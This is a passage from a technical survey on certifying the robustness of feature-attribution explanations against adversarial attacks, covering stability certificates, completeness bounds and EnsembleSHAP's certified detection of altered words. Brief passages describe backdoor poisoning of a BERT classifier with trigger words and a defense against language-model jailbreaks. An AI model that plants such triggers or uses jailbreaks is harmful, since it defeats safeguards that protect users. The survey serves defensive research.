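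If a sufficiency proof covers the change that would undo the attack, the explanation must contain at least one altered feature. Suppose the attacker changed each feature of x by at most ε to produce x′, and a verifier-based explanation of x′ contained none of the altered features. The proof would then guarantee that restoring their original values leaves the label unchanged. But that would turn x′ back into x, which has a different label.

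This is much weaker than certified detection. An altered pixel could be one of hundreds, with nothing to mark it as altered. If the attacker spreads faint noise over the whole image, every pixel is altered and the result is trivial. For a conspicuous patch, ε must be as large as the change to the patch. Wu and colleagues raised ε to 100% for one digit on a small network, but larger values of ε generally make explanations bigger and verification harder.

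Trust regions allow a similar argument. Suppose the model's output for the wrong label is 0.95 at x′ and 0.05 at x, and x lies within the trust region around x′. A linear explanation that is off by at most 0.25 at each point must fall by at least 0.4 from x′ to x, so it must have nonzero weight on at least one altered feature.

Stability in Xue and colleagues' sense has no such consequence, because it only concerns revealing more of x′. An attacker could blank out the one patch that identifies a goldfish, so that the rest of the picture looks like an axolotl. Revealing the blank patch changes nothing, so an explanation can be fully stable and still omit the only patch the attacker touched. The smoothed classifier's radius for the whole image helps, since it also covers replaced features. If that radius is two patches, an attacker cannot have flipped the label by altering only one or two,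 because restoring them would flip it back, which the radius rules out. But the radius certifies only the label, and it would be just as large if the explanation highlighted patches at random.

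## Why does most theory hold the prediction fixed, and what does that leave open?

A sufficiency proof exposes an explanation-preserving attack only in narrow cases, and researchers developed stability certificates for a different kind of attacker. In March 2026, Wang and Jia wrote that theoretical studies of robust attribution are "largely restricted to prediction-preserving attacks" and cited six works as evidence. They present their own proof as the first against explanation-preserving attacks.

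### What the six works hold fixed

One of the six papers, Li and Yu's *Robust Data Valuation with Weighted Banzhaf Values*, doesn't belong on the list. It studies data valuation, which ranks training examples by how much each is worth to a model. Li and Yu look for rankings that stay stable despite the randomness of training, and their setting involves no attacks on inputs. The paper is probably on the list because data valuation uses the same game-theoretic scores as some attribution methods.

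The other five do concern explanations of inputs.

| Work | Kind of result | What it holds fixed | Must the predicted label stay the same? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anani and colleagues | certificate for each pixel | the prediction, in the description of the attack | no, it covers every change within the radius |
| Wang and Kong, 2024 | limit on the angle between two maps | the prediction, in the description of the attack | no, the theorem is for every change up to a given length |
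| Lin and colleagues | limit on the change in removal-based scores | the output under explanation | no, it covers any two inputs |
| *Robust Attribution Regularization* | training method | the true label, in the training loss | no, the prediction may change |
| *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution* | training method | nothing, according to Noppel | no |

Wang and Jia are right about the purpose of this work, but none of the five results requires the prediction to stay unchanged.

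Four of the five papers in the table cite the 2017 paper *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* and set out to stop the attack it demonstrated, which changes attribution maps but leaves predictions alone. Wang and Kong add that researchers had studied defenses against attacks on labels extensively but had neglected defenses for explanations. Treating the two problems separately seems reasonable, but neither field covers an attack that changes the label and keeps the explanation.

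Lin and colleagues start from the intuition that explanations should not vary under imperceptible changes to the input. This is sensible as long as the prediction doesn't vary either. If an imperceptible change switches the prediction from "dog" to "cat", an explanation that stays the same leaves out the most important effect of that change.

### An upper bound where a lower bound is needed

Let D(x, x′) be the distance between the explanations of x and x′. A stability certificate proves that

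D(x, x′) ≤ τ for every x′ within ε of x.

The usual proofs use added noise, curvature or the model's Lipschitz constant to limit how much an explanation can change. They don't use the predicted label, so the limit holds whether or not the label changes. It therefore covers attacks that keep the prediction without requiring us to find which inputs keep their label, which would be hard for a deep network.

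Some of these limits, including Lin and colleagues', apply only to the explanation of one fixed output, so they don't cover a switch from the "dog" map to the "cat" map when the predicted label changes.

To stop explanation-preserving attacks by requiring a visible change, a defender needs the opposite inequality:

D(x, x′) ≥ δ for every x′ within ε of x with F(x′) ≠ F(x).

Here the condition on the label is essential. Without it, the statement would be false for x′ = x, where the distance is zero.

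Smoothness alone can't guarantee this lower bound. A method that returns the same map for every input satisfies every smoothness limit, so no such limit can imply a minimum change.

The two inequalities can also conflict. Suppose an explanation can change by at most 2 per unit of distance between inputs, and a defender wants it to change by at least 0.5 whenever the label flips. If two inputs on opposite sides of the boundary are less than 0.5/2 = 0.25 apart, their explanations differ by less than 0.5, so the defender's requirement fails. Such pairs always exist.

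The defender can avoid this problem either by requiring the change only for clean inputs at least 0.25 from the boundary, or by letting the explanation jump at the boundary and requiring smoothness only among inputs with the same label. In either case, something other than smoothness has to link the explanation to the output. Completeness could do this, and a lower bound published in 2020 relies on it.

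### A label that flips while the explanation holds still

Suppose a bank's model approves a loan if 3a − b is positive, where a is the applicant's income and b their debt, in suitable units. An applicant with income 1 and debt 3.1 scores −0.1, so the model rejects the application. If the applicant understates the debt as 2.9, the score becomes +0.1 and the model approves it.

The gradient of the score is (3, −1) for every application, so it would pass any stability test at any radius. It also gives income the larger weight, although the applicant changed only the debt.

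Multiplying the gradient by the input gives (3, −3.1) for the true application and (3, −2.9) for the false one. The angle between these two explanations is less than 2 degrees. The only visible difference helps the applicant, because the attack moves debt, the altered feature, from above income to below it in the ranking by absolute score.

Explaining the predicted label instead of the score can solve the problem only if the explanation keeps the gradient's signs. The gradient is (−3, 1) for "reject" and (3, −1) for "approve", so every sign changes when the label flips. But the standard gradient method uses absolute values, as Noppel and Wressnegger note, so both explanations become (3, 1).

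Even with the signs, a loan officer could not tell from the explanation whether an application had been altered. The officer sees only the explanation for the application that arrived, and every approval, honest or not, has the explanation (3, −1). To detect an attack by a large change in the explanation, someone would need the clean input's explanation for comparison, but the attacker has replaced that input.

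The same thing can happen within one region of a deep ReLU network, where the outputs before any conversion to probabilities are linear functions like 3a − b. Noppel describes a certificate that finds the largest ball around an input that fits inside its region. Within that ball the gradient of such an output is constant, so the explanation cannot change. But the decision boundary can run through the ball, and an attacker who crosses it succeeds in flipping the label without changing the gradient.

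*Robust Attribution Regularization* contains a theorem that seems to suggest the opposite. For linear models with one layer, training for robust attributions is the same as training for robust predictions, under mild conditions on the loss. In the loan example, an attacker who can change each feature by up to ε can move the score by at most (3 + 1)ε = 4ε. The prediction for an application with a score of 0.1 cannot change as long as ε is below 0.025, and the training is meant to widen such margins.

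The theorem and the example are compatible because they use different explanations. The training method scores features by their contribution to the rise in loss from the clean input to the attacked one. A flipped label raises that loss, so the attack affects the scores. The example uses the gradient of 3a − b, which depends on neither the label nor the loss. However, a loan officer could not use the training method's scores to spot the attack, because computing them requires the clean application.

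### How the definitions of robustness are related

In 2024, Noppel and Wressnegger organized the existing definitions of robust explanations into a hierarchy, which Noppel's thesis extends with fuller proofs. Each definition specifies which pairs of inputs to compare and how much their explanations may differ. In all of them, two explanations count as identical if one is a positive multiple of the other.

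The table shows the twelve combinations, with examples from the thesis.

| Pairs compared | Explanations identical | Difference at most τ | Difference at most K times the distance between inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | too strict to be useful | too strict to be useful | *Smoothed Geometry* |
| Pairs with the same label | too strict to be useful | no example | no example |
| Pairs within ε | gradients inside one linear region | Levine and colleagues' top-feature certificate | *Smoothed Geometry* |
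| Pairs within ε with the same label | no example | *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* | no example |

The three combinations marked as too strict would make explanations say little about individual inputs. If all explanations had to be identical, every input would get the same map. If only explanations for the same label had to be identical, all dogs would get one map and all cats another. The gradient in the loan example meets even these definitions.

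Several implications follow directly from the table:

- A guarantee for more pairs implies the same guarantee for fewer pairs. A limit that holds for all pairs within ε also holds for those that share a label.
- Identical explanations satisfy both of the weaker limits in the same row.
- For pairs within ε, a limit of K times the distance implies a limit of τ, provided τ is at least Kε. With K = 3 and ε = 0.1, the explanations differ by at most 0.3. The 2024 survey misprints this condition as τ ≤ Kε in the statement of the result, but its proof and the thesis have it the right way round.

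The last implication doesn't hold in reverse. Two explanations could differ by 0.3 when their inputs are only 0.001 apart. That would satisfy the fixed limit of 0.3, but the explanation would be changing by 300 per unit of distance.

If a method guarantees identical explanations for any two images within a fixed distance ε of each other, it must give every image the same explanation, because a chain of steps shorter than ε connects any two images. A useful method therefore can't offer this guarantee. The gradient certificate avoids this problem because its radius shrinks to zero at the edge of each linear region.

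A similar argument shows that if the explanations of nearby inputs differ by at most K times the distance between the inputs, the same limit holds for any two inputs, because the changes along the straight line between them add up to at most K times its length. The argument fails for a fixed tolerance, because if each of 100 steps may change the explanation by 0.1, the total change could reach 10. It also fails for text, because there is no input halfway between two words.

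The chain can break if the guarantee covers only inputs with the same label. The images that a model labels "dog" may form separate regions, and any path between these regions must pass through images with other labels, where the guarantee doesn't apply.

In practice, a certificate usually holds around one input, with a radius that differs from input to input. Noppel shows that such certificates cannot always be turned into a general guarantee with a single radius. In his example, which requires the same label and a connected region around each input, only a radius of zero works for all inputs.

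Noppel also proves that even if all inputs with the same label have identical explanations, nearby inputs may not have similar ones. Nearby inputs can lie on opposite sides of the decision boundary, and a guarantee that compares only inputs with the same label doesn't limit how much their explanations differ. When an attacker changes the label, the original and altered inputs form such a pair.

### Why no single definition stops every attacker

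Noppel and Wressnegger connect the hierarchy to the three kinds of attack. Against a prediction-preserving attacker, a defender can use the definitions that compare only inputs with the same label. Those definitions do not cover a dual attacker, who changes the label, so the defender then needs the versions without the same-label condition. But all twelve definitions limit how much explanations may change, so enforcing any of them helps an explanation-preserving attacker.

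As a remedy, Noppel and Wressnegger consider requiring the explanation to change by more than some threshold whenever the label changes. They object that this would help a dual attacker who only wants the explanation to look as different as possible from the original. Their first open research question is how far the requirements for different attackers conflict.

Their objection is weaker than it looks, because a faithful explanation should usually change when the label flips. The dual attacker gains little unless the new explanation is also misleading, and a threshold on distance doesn't distinguish a misleading change from an informative one. The loan example has the same weakness, since the signed explanation changed a great deal without revealing the altered debt.

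Wang and Jia's certified detection avoids this problem because it concerns the top features of the explanation the user receives, so nobody needs the clean input for comparison. Whenever the label changes, at least one altered feature must appear among those top features. This also restricts a dual attacker, though that attacker may still control some of the other top features.

### What a certified prediction already rules out

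Explanation-preserving and dual attacks both have to change the label. If a certificate proves that the label stays the same for every perturbation of the input smaller than R, neither attack can succeed within that radius. This holds for any explanation method, even a useless one that returns the same explanation for every input. A separate guarantee against explanation-preserving attacks therefore matters only for perturbations beyond R.

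Every input within R has the same label, so it makes no difference there whether a stability certificate requires the prediction to stay fixed. Together, a prediction certificate and a stability certificate cover all three kinds of attack up to the smaller of their two radii, provided both apply to the model and the explanation that people use.

If the stability certificate has a larger radius than the label certificate, an attacker may be able to flip the label at distances between the two radii while the certified pixels keep their marks. The earlier example with σ = 0.25 has no such gap, because the label is certified up to 0.32 and the pixel marks only up to 0.17. But if the label had 60% of the votes instead of 90%, it would be certified only up to 0.06, leaving a gap between 0.06 and 0.17. If the method explains whichever label the network predicts for each noisy copy, the user would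 see those marks with the new label, so the stability certificate would guarantee part of what an explanation-preserving attacker wants. Uncertain predictions are the most exposed, so a defender should not rely on the map at distances where the label has no certificate.

The user receives the attacked input, not the clean one. But because distance is symmetric, if the label of the received input is certified up to R, any clean input closer than R has the same label. An attacker can avoid this by making a larger change, because the new input may lie well inside the region of the wrong label and have a large certified radius too.

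Many realistic attacks are larger than R. Changing every color value of a 224 by 224 image by 8 brightness levels gives a Euclidean length of about 12, compared with 0.32 in the example. In the earlier text example of the random subspace method, the input had 100 words, the winning label had 75% of the votes, and the prediction was safe against two swapped words. With three swapped, only 73% of the subsets are certain to be unaffected, and the winner's guaranteed share falls to 48%. The prediction certificate therefore doesn't cover three swaps, and an attacker who makes them may be able to flip the label.

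Wang and Jia's theorem applies from that point on. It assumes that some change within the attacker's limit flips the label, and guarantees that the explanation will include at least a certain number of the altered words. They argue that users need this guarantee most when a strong attack has overcome a certified defense, because users then have to find the words that caused the error. The proof depends on the random subspace method, and Wang and Jia leave secure attribution for general models to future work.

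## Must a changed prediction leave a mark on the explanation?

If the scores in an explanation add up to the model's output, a property called completeness, an attacker who changes the output must also change some of the scores. In *Proper Network Interpretability Helps Adversarial Robustness in Classification*, Boopathy, Liu and colleagues (2020) used this to prove that the explanations must change by at least a minimum amount whenever the label flips. This minimum applies to the explanation maps for the old and new labels combined, and it doesn't guarantee that a user will notice the change.

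The paper replied to two earlier ones. *Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire* presented attacked images whose maps looked much like those of the clean images. *Fooling Network Interpretation in Image Classification* (2018) presented patches that fooled both the classifier and the explanation of the resulting label, and that could make the map uniform to hide any trace of the attack. Boopathy's team pointed out that both papers had compared maps for only one label.

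### The two-label discrepancy and its minimum

Write f_c(x) for the model's score for label c, and I(x, c) for the explanation of that score. An attacker changes a clean input x with label y into an input x′ with label y′. The *two-label discrepancy* is

D(x, x′) = ½ (‖I(x, y) − I(x′, y)‖₁ + ‖I(x, y′) − I(x′, y′)‖₁),

where ‖·‖₁ is the sum of absolute values over all features. If y is "dog" and y′ is "cat", the first term is the total change in the dog map and the second is the total change in the cat map. D is the average of the two.

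Proposition 1 of the paper states that if the explanations satisfy completeness, every successful attack has

D(x, x′) ≥ ½ (f_y(x) − f_y′(x)).

The right-hand side is half the margin on the clean input. It doesn't depend on how much the attacker changed the input. The proof takes five steps:

1. By completeness, the scores in the cat map add up to the cat output minus the baseline output, both before and after the attack. The baseline output is the same each time, so the changes in the scores add up to f_y′(x′) − f_y′(x).
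2. A sum is never larger than the sum of the absolute values. The total change in the cat map is therefore at least f_y′(x′) − f_y′(x).
3. In the same way, the total change in the dog map is at least f_y(x) − f_y(x′).
4. Adding the two inequalities and rearranging gives 2D ≥ [f_y(x) − f_y′(x)] + [f_y′(x′) − f_y(x′)].
5. The model labels x′ as a cat, so the second bracket can't be negative. Leaving it out and dividing by 2 gives the result.

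Suppose the clean image scores 6 for "dog" and 2 for "cat". To flip the label, the attacker must close a gap of 4 by lowering the dog score, raising the cat score or both. Each unit of change in a score requires at least one unit of change in that label's map. The two maps together therefore change by at least 4, and D is at least 2.

The bracket that step 5 leaves out is the margin of the wrong label after the attack. If the attacked image scores 7 for "cat" and 3 for "dog", both margins are 4 and D is at least 4. A wrong prediction with a wide margin therefore leaves a larger mark on the explanation than one with a narrow margin.

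Without completeness, the result can fail. In the loan example, the gradient (3, −1) stayed the same while the decision changed, so the discrepancy was zero. For integrated gradients, Sundararajan and colleagues suggested a baseline with an output near zero, so that the scores sum to roughly the model's output. The theorem doesn't need the baseline's output to be near zero, but it does need the same baseline for both inputs. A baseline computed from the input, such as a blurred copy, would not cancel out in step 1.

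Software also only approximates integrated gradients. If each of the four sums in the proof is off by up to η, the guaranteed discrepancy falls by up to 2η.

### When a stable explanation guarantees a stable label

The theorem also implies that a stability certificate for the explanation can certify the prediction. Suppose someone proves that, for every input within ε of x and every other label, the two-label discrepancy stays below half the margin over that label. Then no input within ε can have a different label, because a flip would require a larger discrepancy. This rules out explanation-preserving attacks within ε. If the scores are 6 for "dog", 2 for "cat" and 1 for "fox", the proof must show that the dog-and-cat discrepancy stays below 2 and the dog-and-fox discrepancy below 2.5.

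A method that returns the same map for every input is no exception, because it violates completeness unless the model's output never changes either.

Existing stability certificates mostly limit quantities that can stay the same while the class scores change. Some protect the ranking of the features, and Wang and Kong's 2024 certificate is meant to limit the angle between two smoothed maps. Suppose the cat score is the product of two features, and the attacker raises the first from 1 to 3 while the second stays at 2. With a baseline of (0, 0), the integrated gradients go from (1, 1) to (3, 3). Their ranking and direction stay the same, but the cat score rises from 2 to 6, enough to match the score for "dog".

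The bound that Lin and colleagues proved for Shapley values does limit the absolute change, but it certifies a label over a much smaller radius than bounding the outputs directly. Suppose every label's output changes by at most L per unit of distance. Over a distance r, the leading label can lose at most Lr and its rival can gain at most Lr, so the label is safe up to a distance of margin/(2L). With the Shapley bound, each of the d values can change by up to 2Lr, which allows a discrepancy of 2dLr, so the theorem certifies the label only up to margin/(4dL). With 50,176 pixels as features, that radius is about 100,000 times smaller than the direct one.

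Some loss of this kind is to be expected, because by step 2 any limit on the total change in a map also limits the change in the output, so one may as well bound the output directly. Wang and Kong came close to doing so in 2023. Their condition for an unchanged label also relies on completeness and two labels, but it adds up the changes in the scores with their signs, so increases and decreases cancel. The label then stays the same as long as the new label's total gains less on the old label's total than the whole margin, which is 4 in the example. The result relies on the same constant-rate assumption as their bound on explanations. By completeness, the signed totals equal the changes in the outputs, so the individual scores no longer matter.

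### How the change can go unnoticed

Checking only one label's map is not enough, because the attacker can put the whole change into the other label's map. If the dog score stays at 6 and the cat score rises from 2 to just above 6, the dog map may not change. If the cat score stays at 2 and the dog score falls to just below 2, the cat map may not change.

Even the explanation that the user sees may be identical before and after the attack. Suppose there are two features and the software shows the map for the predicted label:

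| Input | Dog map | Cat map | Predicted label | Map shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | (5, 1) | (1, 1) | dog | (5, 1) |
| Attacked | (1, 1) | (5, 1) | cat | (5, 1) |

Both maps changed by 4, so D is 4, twice the guaranteed minimum. The theorem compares the old and new maps for each class, whereas the user compares the old dog map with the new cat map. Completeness allows these two maps to be equal because the new cat score equals the old dog score.

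The display can also hide the change, because software often colors a map relative to its largest score. If every score in the dog map falls by a third and every score in the cat map doubles, both totals become 4 and the label is about to flip. D is exactly 2, but neither picture changes. Rescaling a map doesn't lower its correlation with the original either, so the near-perfect correlations in Noppel's experiments don't contradict the theorem.

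The change may also be spread thinly. A 224 by 224 image has 50,176 pixels, so a total change of 2 averages 0.00004 per pixel. How visible this is depends on the size of the other scores. Completeness allows a map whose scores are all positive and add up to 6, where the change is a third of the sum of absolute scores. It also allows a map whose positive scores add up to 500 and negative scores to −494, where the change is only 0.2% of that sum. The theorem uses absolute values instead of Euclidean distance because an evenly spread change of 2 has a Euclidean length of only 0.009.

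A user can't compute D, because doing so requires the clean input and its label. D also doesn't show which features the attacker altered. In the example with the product of two features, the attacker changed only the first feature, but both scores rose from 1 to 3.

### Searching for attacks that leave the maps alone

Boopathy and colleagues tested how small the discrepancy could become in practice on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Restricted ImageNet, a version of ImageNet with a few broad categories. For each image, they searched for an attack that changed the label while disturbing the maps as little as possible. The table gives the results for class activation maps, which satisfy completeness in their networks. The discrepancies are scaled by the range of scores in the clean map. "Sensitivity" is the relative change in the discrepancy for a given relative increase in the attacker's limit.

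| Dataset | Discrepancy, one label | Discrepancy, two labels | Sensitivity, one label | Sensitivity, two labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 3.07 | 3.27 | 0.081 | 0.022 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.95 | 2.50 | 0.145 | 0.050 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 49.3 | 62.0 | 0.101 | 0.033 |

The two-label discrepancy was about a third as sensitive to the attacker's limit as the one-label discrepancy. This fits the theorem, which guarantees a minimum discrepancy for two labels that a larger limit doesn't lower, but guarantees no minimum for one label. In one example, the attack changed the prediction from "monkey" to "fish". When the attack was designed to preserve only the monkey map, the fish map changed even more than under an ordinary attack.

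However, the one-label discrepancies were 78% to 94% as large as the two-label ones, so these attackers were far from evading even the simpler check. That may be because the limits were at most 1.6 times the smallest change that could flip the label, so the attackers had little freedom to control the maps as well. Noppel's attackers preserved the map almost perfectly under a looser limit.

The guaranteed minimum was fairly close to the measured discrepancy. On MNIST, the median discrepancy was 9.82 and the median bound was 8.11. On CIFAR-10, the medians were 4.36 and 3.54.

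### Training on explanations instead of labels

If a small discrepancy prevents a flip, training a network to keep its explanations steady should also protect its predictions. The team therefore added a penalty on the discrepancy to the ordinary training loss. A defender doesn't know which wrong label an attacker will choose, so the penalty weights the change in each other label's map by that label's probability on the attacked input. This weighting weakens the link to the theorem, because when two labels are nearly tied, the new label's map gets a weight of about one half, and the guaranteed minimum falls from half the margin to a quarter.

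One version, Int, trains on the input changes that disturb the maps most. The other, Int2, trains on the changes that most increase the classification error. Unlike adversarial training, neither version trains the network to label attacked images correctly. The table shows accuracy when the attacker tries to change the label and ignores the explanation.

| Training | MNIST, limit 0.3 | MNIST, limit 0.4 | CIFAR-10, limit 8/255 | Restricted ImageNet, limit 8/255 |
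|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0% | 0% | 6% | 4% |
| Adversarial | 89% | 0% | 17% | 7% |
| Int with one label | 12.5% | 8% | 6.5% | – |
| Int | 79% | 14% | 27% | 28% |
| Int2 | 84.5% | 38.5% | 29% | 26.5% |

On MNIST, Int and Int2 were less accurate than adversarial training at the training limit of 0.3, but more accurate beyond it. On CIFAR-10, they were more accurate at the training limit. The large lead on Restricted ImageNet is harder to interpret, because the networks had trained on changes of up to 0.003, less than one brightness level, and the test allowed changes ten times as large. On clean images from that dataset, Int was 66% accurate and adversarial training 79%.

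The one-label version did much worse in the table, which supports the argument for using two labels. But the gap nearly disappeared on a smaller CIFAR-10 network. Under a ten-step attack with a limit of 8/255, the one-label version kept 22% accuracy, Int 23.5% and adversarial training 28%. Each figure comes from only 200 test images, so differences of a few points mean little.

Training with the penalty from *Robust Attribution Regularization* took at least four times as long per epoch as Int. When the penalty was used without an adversarial loss, accuracy on MNIST was 0.5% at the limit of 0.3.

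Int and Int2 also protected the explanations against prediction-preserving attacks. On Restricted ImageNet with a limit of 8/255, the rank correlation between the original and the attacked map was 0.67 after ordinary training, 0.88 after adversarial training and 0.95 after either Int or Int2.

These are results of attacks from 2020, and none is a certificate. The team never proved that a trained network's discrepancy stays below half the margin, which the theorem requires to guarantee a label.

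### What later work confirmed and disputed

In *Are Classification Robustness and Explanation Robustness Really Strongly Correlated?*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2024) dispute a link between the two kinds of robustness that they say earlier papers, including the 2020 paper, had assumed. They trained networks against attacks on labels and added a term that either penalized or rewarded changes in the explanation under random noise. They then attacked each network to make one image's map resemble another's, and took a larger remaining distance between the maps as a sign of robustness.

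On CIFAR-10, accuracy under attack was 35% with either the penalty or the reward. The remaining distance was 1.3 with the penalty and 7.6 with the reward, in the same units. By this measure, the two networks' predictions were equally robust, but oddly, the network trained for steadier maps had much less robust explanations.

Most of that difference existed before the attack. The distances started at 3.6 and 19.0, and the attacker removed 64% of the first and 60% of the second. Chen and colleagues attribute the apparent robustness to the larger starting distance.

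The experiments don't contradict the theorem, because they measured the squared Euclidean distance to another image's map, whereas the theorem compares the absolute change in two labels' maps with the margin. The theorem also holds in only one direction, from sufficiently steady explanations to a steady label. The experiments do count against the broader claim that improving one kind of robustness generally improves the other.

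Noppel found that training against prediction-preserving attacks gives little protection against explanation-preserving ones, which also fits the theorem. This training compares maps only while the label stays the same, so it does not directly limit how far the map of a rival label can grow.

Recent attacks on time series also show how little the theorem restricts what a user sees. On one synthetic dataset, Wang and colleagues changed 85% of the predicted labels to ones they had chosen, and the integrated gradients still matched the original explanation much better than after an ordinary attack. Integrated gradients satisfy completeness, but the study measured whether the important time steps were in the right places, not how much the scores had changed for both labels.

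Taken literally, Wang and Jia's claim to have given the first proof of robustness against explanation-preserving attacks is too broad. A 2020 theorem by Boopathy's team, which Wang and Jia do not cite, had already shown that no such attack can leave both labels' maps unchanged if the explanations are complete and the margin is positive. Boopathy's team had also given a condition under which no such attack exists. Wang and Jia's claim is more defensible for certified detection, which is what they prove.

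The half-margin bound applies to their scores too, because the scores for each label add up to that label's share of the votes. In the earlier example with 100 words and two labels, the winner had 75% of the votes and the other label 25%. If an attacker flips the label, the discrepancy is at least 0.25, or 0.0025 per word on average. No word's score can exceed 0.01, so someone with the clean text would easily see a change of that size. The bound alone doesn't identify which words the attacker replaced.

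## Can an explanation be guaranteed to name the features an attacker changed?

It can for one kind of model, but the published proof covers fewer cases than Wang and Jia claim. They studied classifiers that vote over random subsets of the features. Their attribution method, EnsembleSHAP, computes its scores from those votes. According to their theorem, if an attacker flips the label by changing a few features, at least a stated number of the changed features will be among the top-scoring ones. The main argument holds for two labels and one changed feature, but it has an error when there are three or more labels, and a short example contradicts the theorem there. Most of the detection rates that Wang and Jia report therefore lack a valid proof, although ranking the features differently repairs part of the argument.

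### Voting over random subsets

Researchers first trained models on random subsets of features to make ensembles more accurate. *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation* (Levine and Feizi, 2019) used such subsets to certify that a predicted label stays the same when an attacker changes a small number of features. Its classifier takes a majority vote over predictions from random subsets of k of the d features, with the rest blanked out.

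Only subsets that contain a changed feature can vote differently after an attack. If the attacker changes ρ features, the share of such subsets is

1 − C(d − ρ, k)/C(d, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. No label's share of the votes can rise or fall by more than this. With 100 words, subsets of 20 and one changed word, the limit is 0.20. The attacker can take at most 0.20 from the leading label and give it to the runner-up, so a lead of more than 0.40 is safe.

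Smaller subsets lower the limit but give the classifier less information. On handwritten digits of 784 pixels, Levine and Feizi's classifier was right about 97% of the time with 45 pixels per subset and only 32% of the time with 5. With 45 pixels, the typical digit was safe against any change to 8 pixels. The classifier must also classify mostly blank images, so Levine and Feizi trained it on such images. They encoded each pixel as two numbers, its brightness and 1 minus its brightness, and set both to 0 for a blank so that the network could tell it from a black pixel.

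Zeng, Xu and colleagues built the text version that Wang and Jia use, and described it in *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]* (2023). They certified more than half of the texts in AG News, a collection of news items in four categories, against changes to five words, and more than half of those in SST-2, a collection of sentences from film reviews, against changes to two words. *RobustMask* (2025) applies the same idea to models that rank documents, where an attacker alters a few words to move a document up the list.

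### Scores that come from the votes

EnsembleSHAP reuses the votes that the classifier has already taken. The score of feature i for a label is

(1/d) · Pr(the subset votes for the label, given that it contains i).

Suppose a filter classifies each two-word subset of the message "free prize Tuesday" and votes "spam" whenever the subset contains "free". Two of the three subsets contain "free", and both get a spam vote, so "free" scores 1/3 × 1 = 1/3. "Prize" and "Tuesday" each appear in two subsets, one of which gets a spam vote, so each scores 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6. The three scores add up to 2/3, spam's share of the votes.

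This property of the sum is a form of completeness without a baseline, and Wang and Jia prove that it always holds. They also prove that interchangeable features get equal scores, and that the scores rank features in the same order as the Shapley values of the vote share. For that comparison, they treat a selection with fewer than k features as an even split among the labels.

To simplify computation, EnsembleSHAP drops the rule that a feature without influence must score zero. If a label has 75% of the votes on a 100-word text, a word with no influence scores about 0.0075, out of a maximum of 0.01. A reader should therefore compare words by their rank rather than by the ratios between their scores.

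In practice, the scores come from a random sample of subsets, in which some words appear more often than others by chance. EnsembleSHAP corrects for this by dividing each word's score by the number of times the word appears. Computing the scores takes 0.02 to 0.03 seconds per text once the votes have been collected.

### How well the scores find altered words

Wang and Jia tested the method on SST-2, AG News and IMDb, a collection of longer film reviews. They used BERT, a 2018 language model, as the classifier, with 80% of the words masked and 1,000 subsets per text. Each test used 200 texts.

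In one attack, the attacker replaced words with synonyms until the label changed. The last two columns of the table show how many of the replaced words were among the ten highest-scoring.

| Dataset | Accuracy on clean texts | Attack success | Average number of words replaced | Found by EnsembleSHAP | Found by Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 79% | 92% | 2.5 | 84% | 86% |
| IMDb | 85.5% | 56% | 14.3 | 29% | 24% |
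| AG News | 91% | 87.5% | 11.0 | 53% | 52% |

EnsembleSHAP found about as many replaced words as Shapley values did. The IMDb figure is low partly because the list has only ten words, while the attacker typically replaced fourteen.

In the other attack, the attacker poisoned the training data so that inserting a meaningless trigger word three times produced the label they wanted. The ten highest-scoring words included 93% to 100% of the triggers, compared with 61% to 99% for Shapley values.

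The team also deleted from clean texts the 20% of words that EnsembleSHAP scored highest. This changed the predicted label for 60.5% of texts on SST-2, 74.5% on IMDb and 41% on AG News, compared with 53%, 33% and 28% when the words were ranked by Shapley values. The comparison favors EnsembleSHAP, because the team computed the Shapley values for the underlying BERT model to save time, but measured the effect of the deletions on the vote.

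Another test used jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get a language model to answer harmful requests. The defense runs many shortened copies of a prompt and rejects the prompt if more than 10% of the copies look harmful. For three types of jailbreak, 66%, 43% and 38% of EnsembleSHAP's top ten words belonged to the harmful request. LIME, the best of the other methods, reached 65%, 34% and 33%. The theorem assumes that the label with the most votes wins, so it doesn't cover this defense.

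None of these attackers tried to keep the altered words out of the explanation. The tests therefore show that EnsembleSHAP finds altered words when the attacker isn't trying to hide them, and only the theorem covers attacks that preserve the explanation.

### What the theorem guarantees

Suppose the attacker changes at most T features of a clean input x, and the explanation of the attacked input x′ lists the e features with the highest scores for the new label. The *certified detection size* is the largest number r such that the list includes at least r changed features after any attack that changes the label. Dividing it by T gives the *certified detection rate*.

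The proof is by contradiction:

1. Suppose the attacker changed T features and fewer than r of them are on the list. Then at least T − r + 1 changed features are missing from it, and at least e − r + 1 unchanged ones are on it. None of the missing features scores higher than any of these unchanged ones.
2. The new label must overtake the old one, so it must gain votes. These votes can come only from subsets that contain a changed feature, which raises the changed features' scores for the new label.
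3. An unchanged feature can gain only from subsets that it shares with a changed one. When subsets are small, there are few of these.
4. If the gain in step 2 is large enough and the possible gain in step 3 is small enough, at least one missing feature must outscore an unchanged feature on the list. This contradicts step 1.

Let Δ be the gap between the old and the new label's shares of the vote on the clean input. The theorem guarantees r changed features on the list if, for every possible new label,

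(1/(T − r + 1)) · [Δ/(2k) − (r − 1)/d + A] ≥ B + S/k.

All scores in this condition are for the new label on the clean input. A is the sum of the T − r + 1 lowest scores, and B is the score ranked e − r + 1 from the top. S is the share of subsets that contain a particular unchanged feature and at least one changed feature. The term (r − 1)/d allows for the gains of the changed features that are on the list, since each can gain at most 1/d.

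Wang and Jia give a second condition, which limits the total gain of several unchanged features instead of the gain of each one. Either condition is enough for the guarantee.

The theorem also applies to dual attacks, but not to attacks that only preserve the prediction. The paper is listed at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, as *Intrinsic Explanation of Random Subspace Method for Enhanced Security Applications*. The listing describes guaranteed robustness against "attacks on feature attribution methods", which is broader than what the theorem covers.

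The guarantee is also weaker than the word "detection" suggests. Every explanation has top features, even when nobody has altered the input, so the list alone doesn't show that an attack happened. A reader still has to recognize a word in the list as out of place. The certified number depends on the votes and scores of the clean input, so someone who has only the attacked text can't compute it.

### One changed word in a hundred

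Take a text of 100 words, subsets of 20 and two labels. Suppose the attacker changes one word, the user sees only the highest-scoring word, and every word has the same score for the losing label. Suppose also that the probabilities are exact. The condition then reduces to

Δ/2 ≥ S.

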